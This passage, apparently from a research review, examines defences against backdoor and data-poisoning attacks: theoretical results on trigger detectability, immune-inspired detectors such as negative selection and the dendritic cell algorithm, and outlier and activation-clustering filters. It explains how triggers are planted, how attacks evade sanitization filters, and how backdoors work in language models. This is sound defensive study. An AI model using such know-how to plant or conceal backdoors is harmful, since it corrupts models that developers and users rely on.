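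If the estimates are accurate enough relative to δ, the highest-scoring group contains exactly the examples with the trigger. This method is closest to a harm-signal detector, though Khaddaj and colleagues don't call it one. It measures the size of an effect, and the conclusion that the largest effect is the harmful one depends on the assumption.

Finding the best group exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases, and requires knowing p. The researchers instead used an approximate search, which the guarantee does not cover. It still worked well against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, though each test required training 100,000 models. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one case) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%.

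One attack exposed a gap in the argument about steepness. It poisoned 5% of the data, so a random half already contained enough triggers for the backdoor to work fully. Adding more triggers had no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers had to reduce the training subset to 30% of the data before strength clearly separated poisoned from clean examples. The curve was steep somewhere, as the argument requires, but at a smaller subset size than the one they first measured.

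### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found that the possibility of a backdoor depends on whether the type of model is flexible enough to represent both the correct rule and the attacker's.

Suppose that x₁ is +1 for an email with spammy wording and −1 for any other, and that x₂ is 1 if the email contains KX-41 and 0 if it does not. The filter calls an email spam when

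x₁ + w·x₂ > 0

If no clean email contains the code, w has no effect on clean mail, and poisoned examples can push w to −2. Spam with the code then scores 1 − 2 = −1 and gets through.

Manoj and Blum call this spare room *memorisation capacity*. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, that the model can label in any combination without disturbing its behaviour on clean data. Formally, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k there must be a classifier h of the permitted type such that

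h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[h(x) = h\*(x)] = 1 on clean data

where h\* is the correct classifier. If the allowed triggers can produce at least one such set, a backdoor attack exists. If they can't, no attack meets Manoj and Blum's definition of success. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, when clean data vary in only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. It is zero for some linear classifiers whose clean data fill a solid region, because any change to the weights would then alter some clean predictions.

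The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can approach zero as the dataset grows.

Pichler and colleagues' lower bound disappears in the email example because the poisoned messages lie entirely outside the range of clean ones. An anomaly detector could flag the code. But a real attacker can tolerate an occasional error on clean mail, so they can choose a code that legitimate emails sometimes contain.

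Manoj and Blum also studied detection, under the strong assumption that the defender knows which changes to an input an attacker might make and that none of them should alter the correct label. The defender then trains for low *robust loss*, the share of examples that the model gets wrong under at least one allowed change:

L(h, S) = average over (x, y) in S of [1 if some allowed change makes h(x) differ from y, otherwise 0]

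Suppose the training set contains ordinary spam labelled "spam" and similar spam with KX-41 labelled "not spam". A robust filter has to treat the two alike, so it can't fit both labels. With enough data, the defender either finds a filter with low robust loss, which resists the backdoor, or rejects the dataset as corrupted. In a test on handwritten digits, robust loss on the training set rose with the share of poisoned examples. But the argument depends on wrong labels, so it doesn't cover clean-label attacks.

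Under similar assumptions, filtering out poison and learning a robust model are nearly equivalent. Someone who can remove enough poison while keeping nearly all the clean data can train a robust model if at most a third of the data is poisoned. Conversely, a training method that tolerates a given share of poison can serve as a filter for datasets with half that share. Switching from filtering to robust training therefore doesn't greatly reduce the amount of data a developer needs. The two tasks also need similar computation if there is a fast way to minimise robust loss.

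### Whether working poison must leave a trace

Poison has to change the model, which suggests that it must be detectable. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem by comparing a dataset known to be clean with a poisoned version of it.

For each input and possible label, they calculate a *p-value*, the share of reference examples that fit the data no better than this pair does. Labels with a p-value above a threshold ε form the prediction set. Take an employee who puts on the reading glasses that serve as the trigger in a face-recognition system, with ε = 0.05 and made-up p-values:

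| Label | Using clean data | Using poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's own name | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Director's name | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Prediction set | Employee | Director |

The two sets have no label in common. If both datasets were clean and independent, and the order of the examples carried no information, this would happen with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)² = 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective attack always separates the prediction sets on inputs where it works. If the sets are separate for many inputs, something is wrong with the second dataset.

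The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An attack counts as effective only if the clean data rule out the attacker's label on a triggered input and the poisoned data rule out every other label. This definition is already very close to the separation that the theorem derives. The defender also needs clean data for comparison and some triggered inputs to test. The test can show that a once-trusted source has been poisoned, but not which training examples are responsible.

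It did work in experiments on held-out images. At the highest poisoning rate tried on CIFAR-10, it missed 1.2% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. Against a subtler clean-label attack, it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 3%. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open whether a working poison could have exactly the same distribution as clean data.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, look for a trace in the training data itself. Each example pulls the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. If J measures the attack's success, then the contribution of poisoned examples with a shared pattern z is approximately

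I(z) = −p_z ⟨∇J, ḡ_z⟩, so |I(z)| ≤ p_z · ‖∇J‖ · ‖ḡ_z‖

where p_z is the share of the poison that contains the pattern, ḡ_z is the average gradient of those examples, and ∇J is the direction in which J increases. The contribution is small if the pattern is rare within the poison or if the gradients cancel out. An effective attack therefore needs repetition, and it needs examples that reinforce one another.

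Clean data also contain repetition and reinforcement. Photo captions, for instance, repeat common phrases. Li and colleagues say their derivation does not guarantee that poison will stand out. Their filter looks for repeated text and for images and captions that have different neighbours. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. It failed against some adaptive attacks and removed clean examples from datasets with no poison. The method shares features with both families of detector, because it measures unusual patterns but selects them for their predicted effect.

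Other theory suggests that the most effective triggers are somewhat unusual. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), the best trigger moves an input in the direction where clean data become sparse fastest. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that attacks on the classifiers it analyses work best along directions in which clean data vary least. But it finds that success peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines, so an attacker has no reason to keep making the trigger stronger and more conspicuous.

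*Pick your Poison* (2023) found that methods that search a trained model for possible triggers detected attacks more easily when the attacks were more effective. But an attacker can choose a less effective attack that leaves a fainter trace, and none of these results establishes a minimum trace that every working poison must leave in the data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who finds one trigger may want to know the whole rule, because an attacker whose trigger is a writing style can produce endless new examples. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned labels can't install a rule that only the attacker can work out.

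Let V(x) be 1 if input x should set off the backdoor and 0 if it should not. The attacker's dataset S consists of inputs labelled according to V. Training on S produces a model, and B checks whether the backdoor fires. Together, the steps give

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the backdoor works reliably, h agrees with V on nearly all inputs, so the attacker's training procedure is a method for learning V from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and recover V about as accurately. It follows that if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, an attacker can't install that rule with poisoned labels either.

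Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the backdoored models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both accuracies stayed near 50%, which is chance.

The theorem applies only if the secret rule reaches the model through the labels. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proved that undetectable backdoors are possible, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) described newer ones. Both kinds require a malicious trainer, so poisoned data alone is not enough to plant them.

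Kaneko's defender also starts with inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Harm-signal detectors likewise need inputs that bring out the harm, and a developer whose model has a dormant backdoor has none. In one of Kaneko's experiments, an existing search method supplied the inputs, guided by the bad output the attacker wanted. Those inputs were enough to recover triggers made of up to eight separate strings of text. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reach the target accuracy of 95%.

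## Artificial immune systems: negative selection against the dendritic cell algorithm

Computer scientists have based detectors on both immunological theories, mostly to protect files and networks. Negative selection, published in 1994, imitates Burnet's purge. It generates random detectors, discards those that match normal data and uses the rest to find anomalies. The dendritic cell algorithm, published in 2005, is based on danger theory and classifies an item by the danger and safe signals present when it processed the item. Danger theory's mixed record in biology doesn't determine whether the algorithm works. Aickelin and Cayzer made that point when they proposed borrowing the theory, since they only wanted to know whether it would help them build better systems.

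### Negative selection step by step

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, wanted to notice when something, such as a virus, had changed a file. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Cut the protected file into strings of equal length. These strings are "self".
2. Generate random strings of the same length. Discard any that match a self string and keep the others as detectors.
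3. Compare the detectors with the file from time to time. If a detector ever matches, the file has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. One of the paper's examples splits a 16-bit file into the strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and sets r to 2. The algorithm discards the candidates 1000 and 1100 because they agree with 0000 in the last three and last two positions, respectively. The candidate 1101 matches none of the four strings, so it becomes a detector.

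The only possible detector in this example is 1101, because every other four-bit string shares two neighbouring bits with something in the file. Twelve four-bit strings are foreign to the file, and 1101 matches eight of them. The other four (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010) are called holes. No valid detector can detect a hole, because anything that matches it also matches self. The string 1000, for instance, consists entirely of pairs that occur at the same positions in the file. Forrest and colleagues recognised that a virus might consist of pieces of the program it infects, and suggested cutting the file into different lengths on different computers.

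The cost of the method follows from a short calculation. Let P_M be the probability that two random strings match, N_S the number of self strings and P_f the acceptable chance of missing one random change. The number of detectors needed is

N_R = −ln P_f / P_M

A random candidate survives the purge with probability (1 − P_M) to the power N_S, so the number of candidates to generate is

N₀ = N_R / (1 − P_M)^N_S

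With 32-bit strings and r = 8, P_M is about 0.05, and 46 detectors should catch a change about nine times in ten, regardless of file size. But the number of candidates needed to produce those detectors rises steeply with the number of self strings. Eight self strings require 69 candidates, 128 require about 33,600, and for 655 the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁶.

In tests on random strings, Forrest and colleagues needed about as many candidates as the formula predicted, though with 128 self strings the detectors caught 84% of changes rather than the predicted 91%. Real files required far fewer candidates than predicted. The researchers infected a small DOS program of 655 strings with a virus that altered about 76 of them. With r = 9, the formula gives roughly 100 million candidates to produce ten detectors, but they needed only 7,274, probably because real programs contain a lot of repetition.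 The ten detectors caught the virus in all 100 trials. Smaller changes were harder to catch. When the researchers changed a single instruction in another program, 50 detectors caught the change 38% of the time and 100 detectors caught it 76% of the time.

Each computer generates its own random detectors, so an attacker who has learned to avoid one set has learned little about the others. If the detectors on one computer miss a change 62% of the time, five computers with independent detectors will all miss it about 9% of the time.

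The file must be clean when the algorithm generates the detectors. Someone protecting a program can often ensure this by starting from the original copy, but a dataset scraped from the web has no such copy.

### LISYS

A network has no original copy either, because normal traffic keeps changing. Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* therefore replaces the single purge of detectors with a continuous one in LISYS, a system that looks for intrusions on a local network. LISYS encodes each connection as a 49-bit string representing the two computers and the service they use.

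The system generates each new detector at random, compares it with the traffic for a trial period, and deletes it if it matches anything. A detector that survives needs several matches within a short time to raise an alarm, and a human operator then decides whether the connection is an intrusion. If the operator does nothing, the system deletes the detector so that it cannot raise the same false alarm again. If the operator confirms the alarm, the detector can become a long-lived "memory" detector, which needs only one match to raise an alarm. The system also deletes other detectors at random and replaces them, so the population gradually adapts to changes in normal traffic.

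LISYS is therefore a less pure test of self–nonself theory than its reputation suggests. Its random detectors flag unusual connections, but a human operator decides which are harmful. Hofmeyr and Forrest even use "nonself" to mean only what is harmful to the body. Aickelin and Cayzer objected to relying on an operator because it takes up staff time and leaves the network exposed while the system waits for an answer.

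The researchers tested LISYS on traffic from 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. They logged 2.3 million connections over 50 days, along with seven real intrusive incidents, mostly probes for weaknesses. They report that LISYS detected intrusions effectively with a low rate of false positives, and Hofmeyr writes in his dissertation that users can trade detection against false positives.

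However, the researchers had first removed about 800,000 connections from noisy sources such as web and file servers. Those servers continually connect to new computers, so their traffic has no stable normal pattern. Removing them was reasonable for testing the system, but it also removed the connections most likely to cause false positives. A large collection of web text resembles the traffic they removed more than the traffic they kept, because nearly every document in it is new. In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman later studied a simplified version of the system on more controlled data to find out which settings mattered most for reducing false positives.

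LISYS also has a partial remedy for holes. Each computer rearranges the bits of every string in its own fixed, random order before looking for matches. Bits that are neighbours on one computer are far apart on another, so the second may detect a string that is a hole on the first.

The system has no comparable remedy for an intruder who is present most of the time. It deletes new detectors that match the intruder's connections during their trial period, and so comes to treat the intrusion as normal. Hofmeyr and Forrest accept this limitation, which follows from their assumption that normal events are frequent and foreign ones rare.

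### Why negative selection scales badly

Besides requiring many candidates, negative selection needs detectors that cover the space of everything abnormal, which grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Artificial Dendritic Cells* (2009), Greensmith and Aickelin credit Kim and Bentley with showing the problem experimentally in 2001 and Stibor with proving it in 2006. According to Aickelin and Cayzer, Kim and Bentley objected that a larger system has more self and more nonself, which makes it increasingly hard to find detectors that cover enough of the space with an acceptable amount of computation.

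One response was to drop strings. In later versions, each item is a point whose coordinates are its features, and each detector is a ball that reacts to any point inside it. This suits measurements better than bits do, but the coverage problem remains. Suppose that every feature runs from 0 to 1 and that 1,000 detectors each have a radius of 0.1. The largest share of the space they could possibly cover, ignoring overlaps, is:

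| Number of features | Volume of one ball | Combined volume of 1,000 balls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 31 times the whole space |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 4 times the whole space |
| 4 | 0.00049 | 49% of the space |
| 5 | 0.000053 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.00000000026 | 0.00003% |

Two features leave plenty of room for overlap, but at ten features the detectors cover almost nothing. An internal representation in a neural network commonly has hundreds or thousands of numbers.

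Stibor and colleagues (2005) compared a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary around normal examples, with a version of negative selection whose detectors vary in size. According to *Going back to our roots*, a review of biologically inspired computing, the support vector machine did as well or better, while the results of negative selection depended crucially on a size setting. The comparison was simple, but it was a poor result for negative selection, because the support vector machine learns from the same normal data and doesn't have to fill the rest of the space with detectors.

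### Efficient versions for strings

Researchers have since found ways to run negative selection on strings with much less computation. *Implementing Immune Repertoire Models Using Weighted Finite State Machines* (Schröder, Wortel and Textor, 2023) describes how to store a huge set of detectors without listing them. A finite state machine is a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character, and every path through the diagram spells out a string. Strings that share parts can share arrows, so a machine with only 7 states and 18 arrows can represent all 729 strings of length six made from the characters 0, 1 and 2.

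With this method, a computer can generate billions of detectors in seconds. Researchers had earlier used the same idea to refute claims that generating detectors under the usual matching rules was NP-hard. Some other matching rules can still produce machines of exponential size in the worst case.

Once it is possible to use every valid detector, negative selection turns out to be less distinctive than it seemed. Consider its opposite, positive selection, which keeps the detectors that match at least one normal string. Between them, the two methods keep every possible detector exactly once. For any new string t, the number of detectors that match t is then

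(matches kept by positive selection) + (matches kept by negative selection) = constant

under the common matching rules. A high anomaly score from negative selection is therefore just a low similarity score from positive selection. The elaborate purge does the same job as measuring how much a string resembles the normal data.

Working at the larger scale, Schröder and colleagues also found a fault that they believe nobody had noticed before. They trained detectors on three-letter sequences from English text and tested whether the detectors could pick out Latin. The detectors performed reasonably well with small training sets, but their performance fell as the sets grew to several thousand sequences.

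This happens because the standard algorithm records only whether a pattern occurs, not how often. Few English words contain "llj", but a single "killjoy" in the training text is enough to make the sequence count as normal, and a long enough text will contain nearly every sequence. The researchers fixed this by weighting each detector by the number of training strings it matches. The weighted version kept improving or held up as the data grew, and it was less sensitive to the choice of r.

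Schröder and colleagues don't expect artificial immune systems to match modern neural networks at finding anomalies in text soon. They study the artificial systems mainly to understand real ones, where recent evidence has cast doubt on the simple account of negative selection.

### The dendritic cell algorithm

The dendritic cell algorithm treats an item as suspicious if it repeatedly appears when something is going wrong, regardless of what the item looks like. *Detecting Danger* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer, 2010) compares this method to guilt by association.

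The algorithm receives two streams of data. One consists of the items to judge, such as the identity numbers of programs running on a computer. The other consists of measurements of the computer's condition, which the user has sorted into three main categories beforehand:

- *Pathogen signals* are confident signs of trouble, such as a burst of network errors. They correspond to Janeway's microbial patterns.
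- *Danger signals* might indicate trouble if they are high, such as the number of network packets sent per second.
- *Safe signals* indicate normal operation, such as a healthy average packet size.

A population of simulated cells, often 100, samples both streams. Each cell stores the items it meets and keeps three running totals. It adds up the signals using fixed weights, which Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *Further Exploration of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, give as follows:

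| Running total | Pathogen | Danger | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costimulation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Semi-mature | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mature | 2 | 1 | −3 |

The costimulation total determines how long a cell samples. When it exceeds the cell's own threshold, the cell stops sampling and compares the other two totals. If the mature total is larger, the cell labels everything it has collected as dangerous; otherwise, it labels everything as safe. The algorithm then replaces or resets the cell. Because the thresholds differ, some cells sample over short periods and others over long ones.

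Let P, D and S be the summed pathogen, danger and safe signals over a cell's life. The cell signals danger when

2P + D − 3S > 3S

and so when

2P + D > 6S

A unit of safe signal therefore cancels three units of pathogen signal or six units of danger signal. Take a cell with P = 20 and D = 50, so that 2P + D = 90:

| Safe signal S | Mature total | Semi-mature total | 6S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
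| 10 | 90 − 30 = 60 | 30 | 60 | Danger |
| 30 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 90 | 180 | Safe |

The result changes at S = 15 because the stronger sign of health outweighs the signs of trouble, which are the same in both rows. The developers included this suppression to reduce false alarms, after experiments with real dendritic cells.

Versions of the dendritic cell algorithm have used different weights. Greensmith and colleagues give the safe signal a weight of 1 in the semi-mature total, which changes the rule to 2P + D > 4S when the other weights stay the same. With P = 20, D = 50 and S = 20, the algorithm signals danger under this rule but not under the unchanged one.

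Some applications add a fourth signal, inflammation, which multiplies the other signals. This gives a moment more weight in the cell's totals, so the cell's decision comes sooner. Inflammation can't turn a safe moment into a dangerous one, because it raises the mature and semi-mature contributions alike.

Finally, the algorithm scores each type of item by the share of its appearances that cells labelled dangerous. If cells presented a program 200 times, 170 of them in a dangerous context, its score is 170 / 200 = 0.85. Items that score above a threshold chosen by the user are flagged. A single cell's mistake has little effect if the same type of item appears many times.

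### A set of straight lines

On a graph with axes P, D and S, the rule 2P + D > 6S separates dangerous combinations from safe ones with the flat surface 2P + D = 6S. A method that divides its data with a flat surface, or a straight line in two dimensions, is called a linear classifier.

Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009) proved in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* that the algorithm's signal processing is a collection of linear classifiers with parallel boundaries. All the cells use the same weights, which fix the boundary's angle, so combining many cells can't bend the boundary. The researchers concluded that the algorithm was of highly limited use on complex problems.

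For example, suppose a server normally sends either very little traffic or, during a backup, a great deal, and only a moderate amount points to an intruder. A linear rule based on traffic alone can't flag the moderate amount without also flagging one of the extremes. The algorithm also doesn't learn its weights from data, so a user whose signals don't suit the fixed weights has to find better signals.

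The developers accepted the analysis. Several of them joined one of the algorithm's critics to write *Quiet in class* (2011), which describes the classification stage as flawed and examines whether the rest of the algorithm is worth saving. The algorithm's cells add up signals over time before they produce an output, which smooths out noise. The researchers isolated this smoothing and tested it on 100 artificial datasets. Each dataset switched between normal and anomalous states in long blocks, and across the datasets the two states ranged from completely overlapping to clearly separate.

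They compared the dendritic cell algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns its boundary from labelled examples. They also tried the support vector machine with two kinds of smoothing, one over a fixed number of items and the other over a varying number, as in the dendritic cell algorithm. From worst to best, the order was:

1. the support vector machine alone
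2. the dendritic cell algorithm
3. the support vector machine with varying smoothing
4. the support vector machine with fixed smoothing

Smoothing evidently helps when a state lasts for a while, because a classifier that is right only slightly more than half the time will usually be right when its outputs are averaged over a long block. But ordinary smoothing worked better than the immune-inspired kind. Gu and colleagues warned that "fixing" the algorithm by replacing each part with a better standard one might leave nothing of the original. They had not yet tested the algorithm's mixture of short-lived and long-lived cells or its sampling of items.

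The dendritic cell algorithm's developers later produced a deterministic version, because the earlier one had more than 15 adjustable settings and so much randomness that nobody could tell which component was doing the detecting. The newer version is easier to analyse, but Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin (2013) acknowledge in *The Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Intrusion Detection* that it still doesn't adapt to the data.

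### The comparison on KDD 99

In *Further Exploration of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, Gu and colleagues compared the dendritic cell algorithm, negative selection with 1,000 fixed-size detectors, and C4.5, a decision tree that learns a series of yes-or-no questions from labelled examples. They used the standard 10% sample (494,021 connections) of KDD 99, a public collection of network connections labelled as normal or as attacks.

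| Method | Anomalies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dendritic cell algorithm, basic version | 73.8% | 0% |
| Same, with copied items or short time windows | 74.4–75.6% | 0% |
| Same, with time windows of 100 and 1,000 | 71.9% and 70.0% | 4.0% and 2.0% |
| Negative selection, 2 features | 98.4% | 37.1% |
| Negative selection, 3 features | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Negative selection, 4 features | 9.0% | 0.7% |
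| Negative selection, 5 features | 0% | 0.007% |
| Negative selection, 6 to 10 features | 0% | 0% |
| Decision tree | 98.8% | 0.8% |

The method based on danger theory appeared to do far better than the one based on self–nonself theory, and the decision tree found more than either. The collapse of negative selection is consistent with the calculated shrinking of the balls. The paper's text puts the first complete failure at six features, but its table shows no detections at five. The comparison between the two immune algorithms is much less informative than it looks, for three reasons.

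First, the danger signals depended partly on the labels. The researchers ranked the features by information gain, a measure of how well each feature predicts the label, then used histograms to sort ten of them into pathogen, danger and safe signals. They also set the final threshold at 0.8 because 80% of the connections were attacks. The paper describes the algorithm as unsupervised, meaning that it learns without labels, but the researchers used labels to set it up. Negative selection used the same ten features but was trained only on normal connections.

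The developers' first test had a similar weakness. The prototype in *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection* (2010) classified 700 records of possible breast cancer cells using signals that the researchers calculated from the average values in one of the two labelled classes.

The second problem is that the researchers scored the dendritic cell algorithm on types of connection (combinations of protocol, service and status flag) but scored the other two methods on individual connections. A type with a hundred thousand connections counts the same as a type with ten. The algorithm's printed detection rates are all multiples of 1/160, which would fit ten runs over 16 anomalous types. If so, a rate of 75% means that the algorithm found 12 of the 16 types on average, and the share of attacks it found could be much higher or much lower.

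The third is an error in the printed figures. The share of normal connections that a detector passes and the share that it flags must add up to 1, but for negative selection with two to five features they add up to 0.8 (0.429 and 0.371 with two features). If both of those figures have the wrong denominator, the true false-positive rate with two features would be about 46%, but the paper doesn't give enough information to confirm this. A correction of that size wouldn't change the pattern of results, but the exact rates can't be quoted with confidence.

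The dendritic cell algorithm's failures were consistent. Gu and colleagues made up to 100 copies of each item so that more cells would sample it, but this made no significant difference. Some items had misleading signals, and the additional cells received the same signals and misclassified the items in the same way. Adding cells can average out a harm-signal detector's random errors, but it can't correct for a badly chosen signal.

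KDD 99 is also an odd test case for detecting poisoned data because attacks make up four-fifths of it, so a program that flagged every connection would have a precision of 80%. With one poisoned example in 12,000, as in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack, even a small false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than detections.

### When "danger" means "unusual"

In later work, the developers tried to do without labels by choosing and sorting the signals with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Gu and colleagues report relatively high true-positive rates and low false-positive rates, without needing expert knowledge of the problem.

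But the analysis ranks signals by how much they vary, without measuring harm, and the algorithm treats that ranking as a ranking of danger. An earlier system by Twycross and Aickelin went further in this direction, since it took its second signal from data outside the normal range. Both systems borrow danger theory's requirement that a signal confirm a match or accompany an item, but the signal they use measures deviation from what is common or expected, as an anomaly detector does.

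The dendritic cell algorithm is therefore hard to classify as either an anomaly detector or a harm-signal detector. Its developers call it an anomaly detector, but it is closer to a harm-signal detector when it uses signals such as error messages, because it then links items to an observed bad effect. If its signals are chosen by variance, it is mostly an anomaly detector that examines an item's surroundings rather than the item itself. Evidence that the algorithm works supports using harm for detection only if its signals track harm.

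### Bystanders

Judging items by their surroundings has a characteristic drawback. Greensmith and Aickelin tested the algorithm on a computer that an insider was using to secretly scan the network for open ports. The items were running programs, and each program produced another copy of its identity number whenever it made a request to the operating system. Two kinds of network error served as pathogen signals, packets sent per second as one danger signal, and a remote login with full privileges as inflammation.

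The algorithm distinguished the scan from ordinary programs and did significantly better than a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar data. But it raised a few false alarms about a normal program that was as active as the scanner at exactly the same time. Greensmith and Aickelin call this the bystander effect.

Suppose a cell collects ten requests from the scanner and ten from a web browser, and then signals danger. It labels all twenty as dangerous, because its totals don't show which program the danger came from. Both programs score near 1 if the browser runs only during the scan. If the browser instead makes 100 requests during the scan and 900 at quiet times, its score falls to about 0.1, while the scanner's stays high.

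The dendritic cell algorithm can clear a harmless program of suspicion only if it sometimes runs without the malicious one. If the two always run together, adding more cells doesn't help. Harmless material in the body's danger zone is also at risk of being mistaken for a threat, but the T cells that match it die once the danger signals stop.

A developer who measures harm batch by batch during training would have the same difficulty. If the model misbehaves after a batch of 256 examples, one of which is poisoned, the developer has to suspect all 256. Shuffling the data and repeating the measurement would gradually separate the poisoned example from the clean ones, which would mostly appear in harmless batches. This works only if a single poisoned example has a measurable effect, and each repetition requires another round of training.

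### Immune algorithms and poisoned training data

The tests so far involved files, networks and ordinary text. Mohabir and Leung (2025) applied an immune-inspired method to poisoned training data, but they used an immune network, which applies neither of the two theories directly. Immune networks are based on Niels Jerne's 1974 theory that immune cells interact with one another even when nothing foreign is present. In the corresponding algorithms, data stimulates the simulated cells that match it, and neighbouring cells can strengthen or suppress them. Strongly stimulated cells make more copies of themselves. The algorithms neither remove detectors that match normal data nor use a signal of harm, so Mohabir and Leung's results can't be used to decide between self–nonself theory and danger theory.

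The earlier evidence suggests that poisoned data can make negative selection remove the detectors needed to catch it. If the developer of the spam filter uses all 10,000 emails as the sample of normal data, the algorithm will discard any detector that matches the code KX-41, and it would do so even if only one email contained the code. Schröder and colleagues' weighted version would do better, because the code appears only 20 times and so gets a lower normality score than common phrases, but an equally rare harmless code would score just as low.

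A developer could avoid contaminating the detectors by using a small, trusted sample. The detectors would then react to everything the sample left out, including legitimate new topics, and images or internal representations would again have too many dimensions. Negative selection with a full set of detectors only measures similarity to normal strings, so a developer might as well measure that similarity directly.

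The dendritic cell algorithm needs data in a meaningful order, though it doesn't need a clean sample. Greensmith and Aickelin say it is not particularly suited to randomly ordered data, and developers usually shuffle training data. Its smoothing works when a dangerous state lasts long enough to stand out from noise. Poison as rare as one image in 12,000 would produce only brief signals, which the smoothing would tend to remove along with the noise.

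The algorithm also requires many observations of each type of item. A developer could meet this requirement by scoring sources, such as websites or contributors, rather than single examples. That might expose a source that supplies mostly poison. But if a website contributes 1,000 pages and only five are poisoned, the other 995 will usually appear in safe surroundings and lower the site's score.

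Several immune-inspired defences from 2026 protect AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. These defences address attacks on running agents, so they offer little evidence about detecting poisoned training data.

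## Experiments with detectors that look for unusual training examples

Negative selection indirectly measures how much an item resembles normal data. Researchers who defend image classifiers have mostly measured this resemblance directly, either in the raw data, such as a photo's pixels, or in a trained network's internal representations. They usually describe their methods as outlier detection or clustering, so calling them anomaly detectors stays close to their own description.

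### Filtering the raw data

The simplest filter scores every training example for how odd it looks, discards the few per cent with the highest scores and trains the model on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways to calculate the score:

- the distance from the average example with the same label
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes
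- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour
- the distance from the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example (some filters for text work in a similar way, by discarding passages that a language model finds improbable)

The attacks in these tests aimed to lower a classifier's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and the filter removed 5% of each class. None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past the filters.

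Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters. The attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review sentiment classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. They measured the damage rather than the share of poison caught, but this much damage would be unlikely if the filters had removed most of the poison.

An example is unusual only in comparison with other examples, and the attacker supplies some of those. If six poisoned emails are nearly identical, each has five close neighbours, so the neighbour filter passes them all, however little they resemble real mail. An attacker can't move a class average very far with a few poisoned examples, but can place them just within the permitted distance from it.

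The attacks raised the error rate of a dog-versus-fish classifier from 1% to 8% but barely affected one that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Earlier researchers had speculated that such differences depend partly on how well separated the classes are.

### Activation clustering

A backdoor trigger may change very few pixels and still change the network's output completely, so the poison may be easier to find inside the network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, based a detector on this idea. (Their lead author is not the Chen of the face-recognition attack.) It has four steps:

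1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record each training example's internal representation at the last hidden layer, and compress it to ten numbers.
3. Take the examples of one class at a time and split them into two clusters of similar representations.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

In one test, the attacker put a sticker on images of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network gave these images the same output as real speed-limit signs, but it did so by detecting the features of a stop sign plus a sticker rather than those of a speed-limit sign. The researchers expected the network's internal representations to reflect that difference.

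With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly. Clustering the digits' raw pixels instead sorted only 58.6% correctly. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% poisoned. It also worked when the researchers merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one varied class.

These shares of poisoned examples are much larger than the one image in 12,000 that was enough for the face-recognition attack. On the traffic signs, the researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor when they poisoned 10% of the class or less.

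The fourth step is difficult because the clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Clean classes often split roughly in half, though some split 70 to 30. A developer could treat any small cluster as poison, but only by assuming a limit on how much poison there is. A score for how distinct the two clusters are was between 0.09 and 0.33 for poisoned classes and between 0.07 and 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap.

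The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then have it classify the examples left out. If the new network assigns most of them their original labels, the cluster is probably clean. The researchers divided the number of examples that received their original label by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

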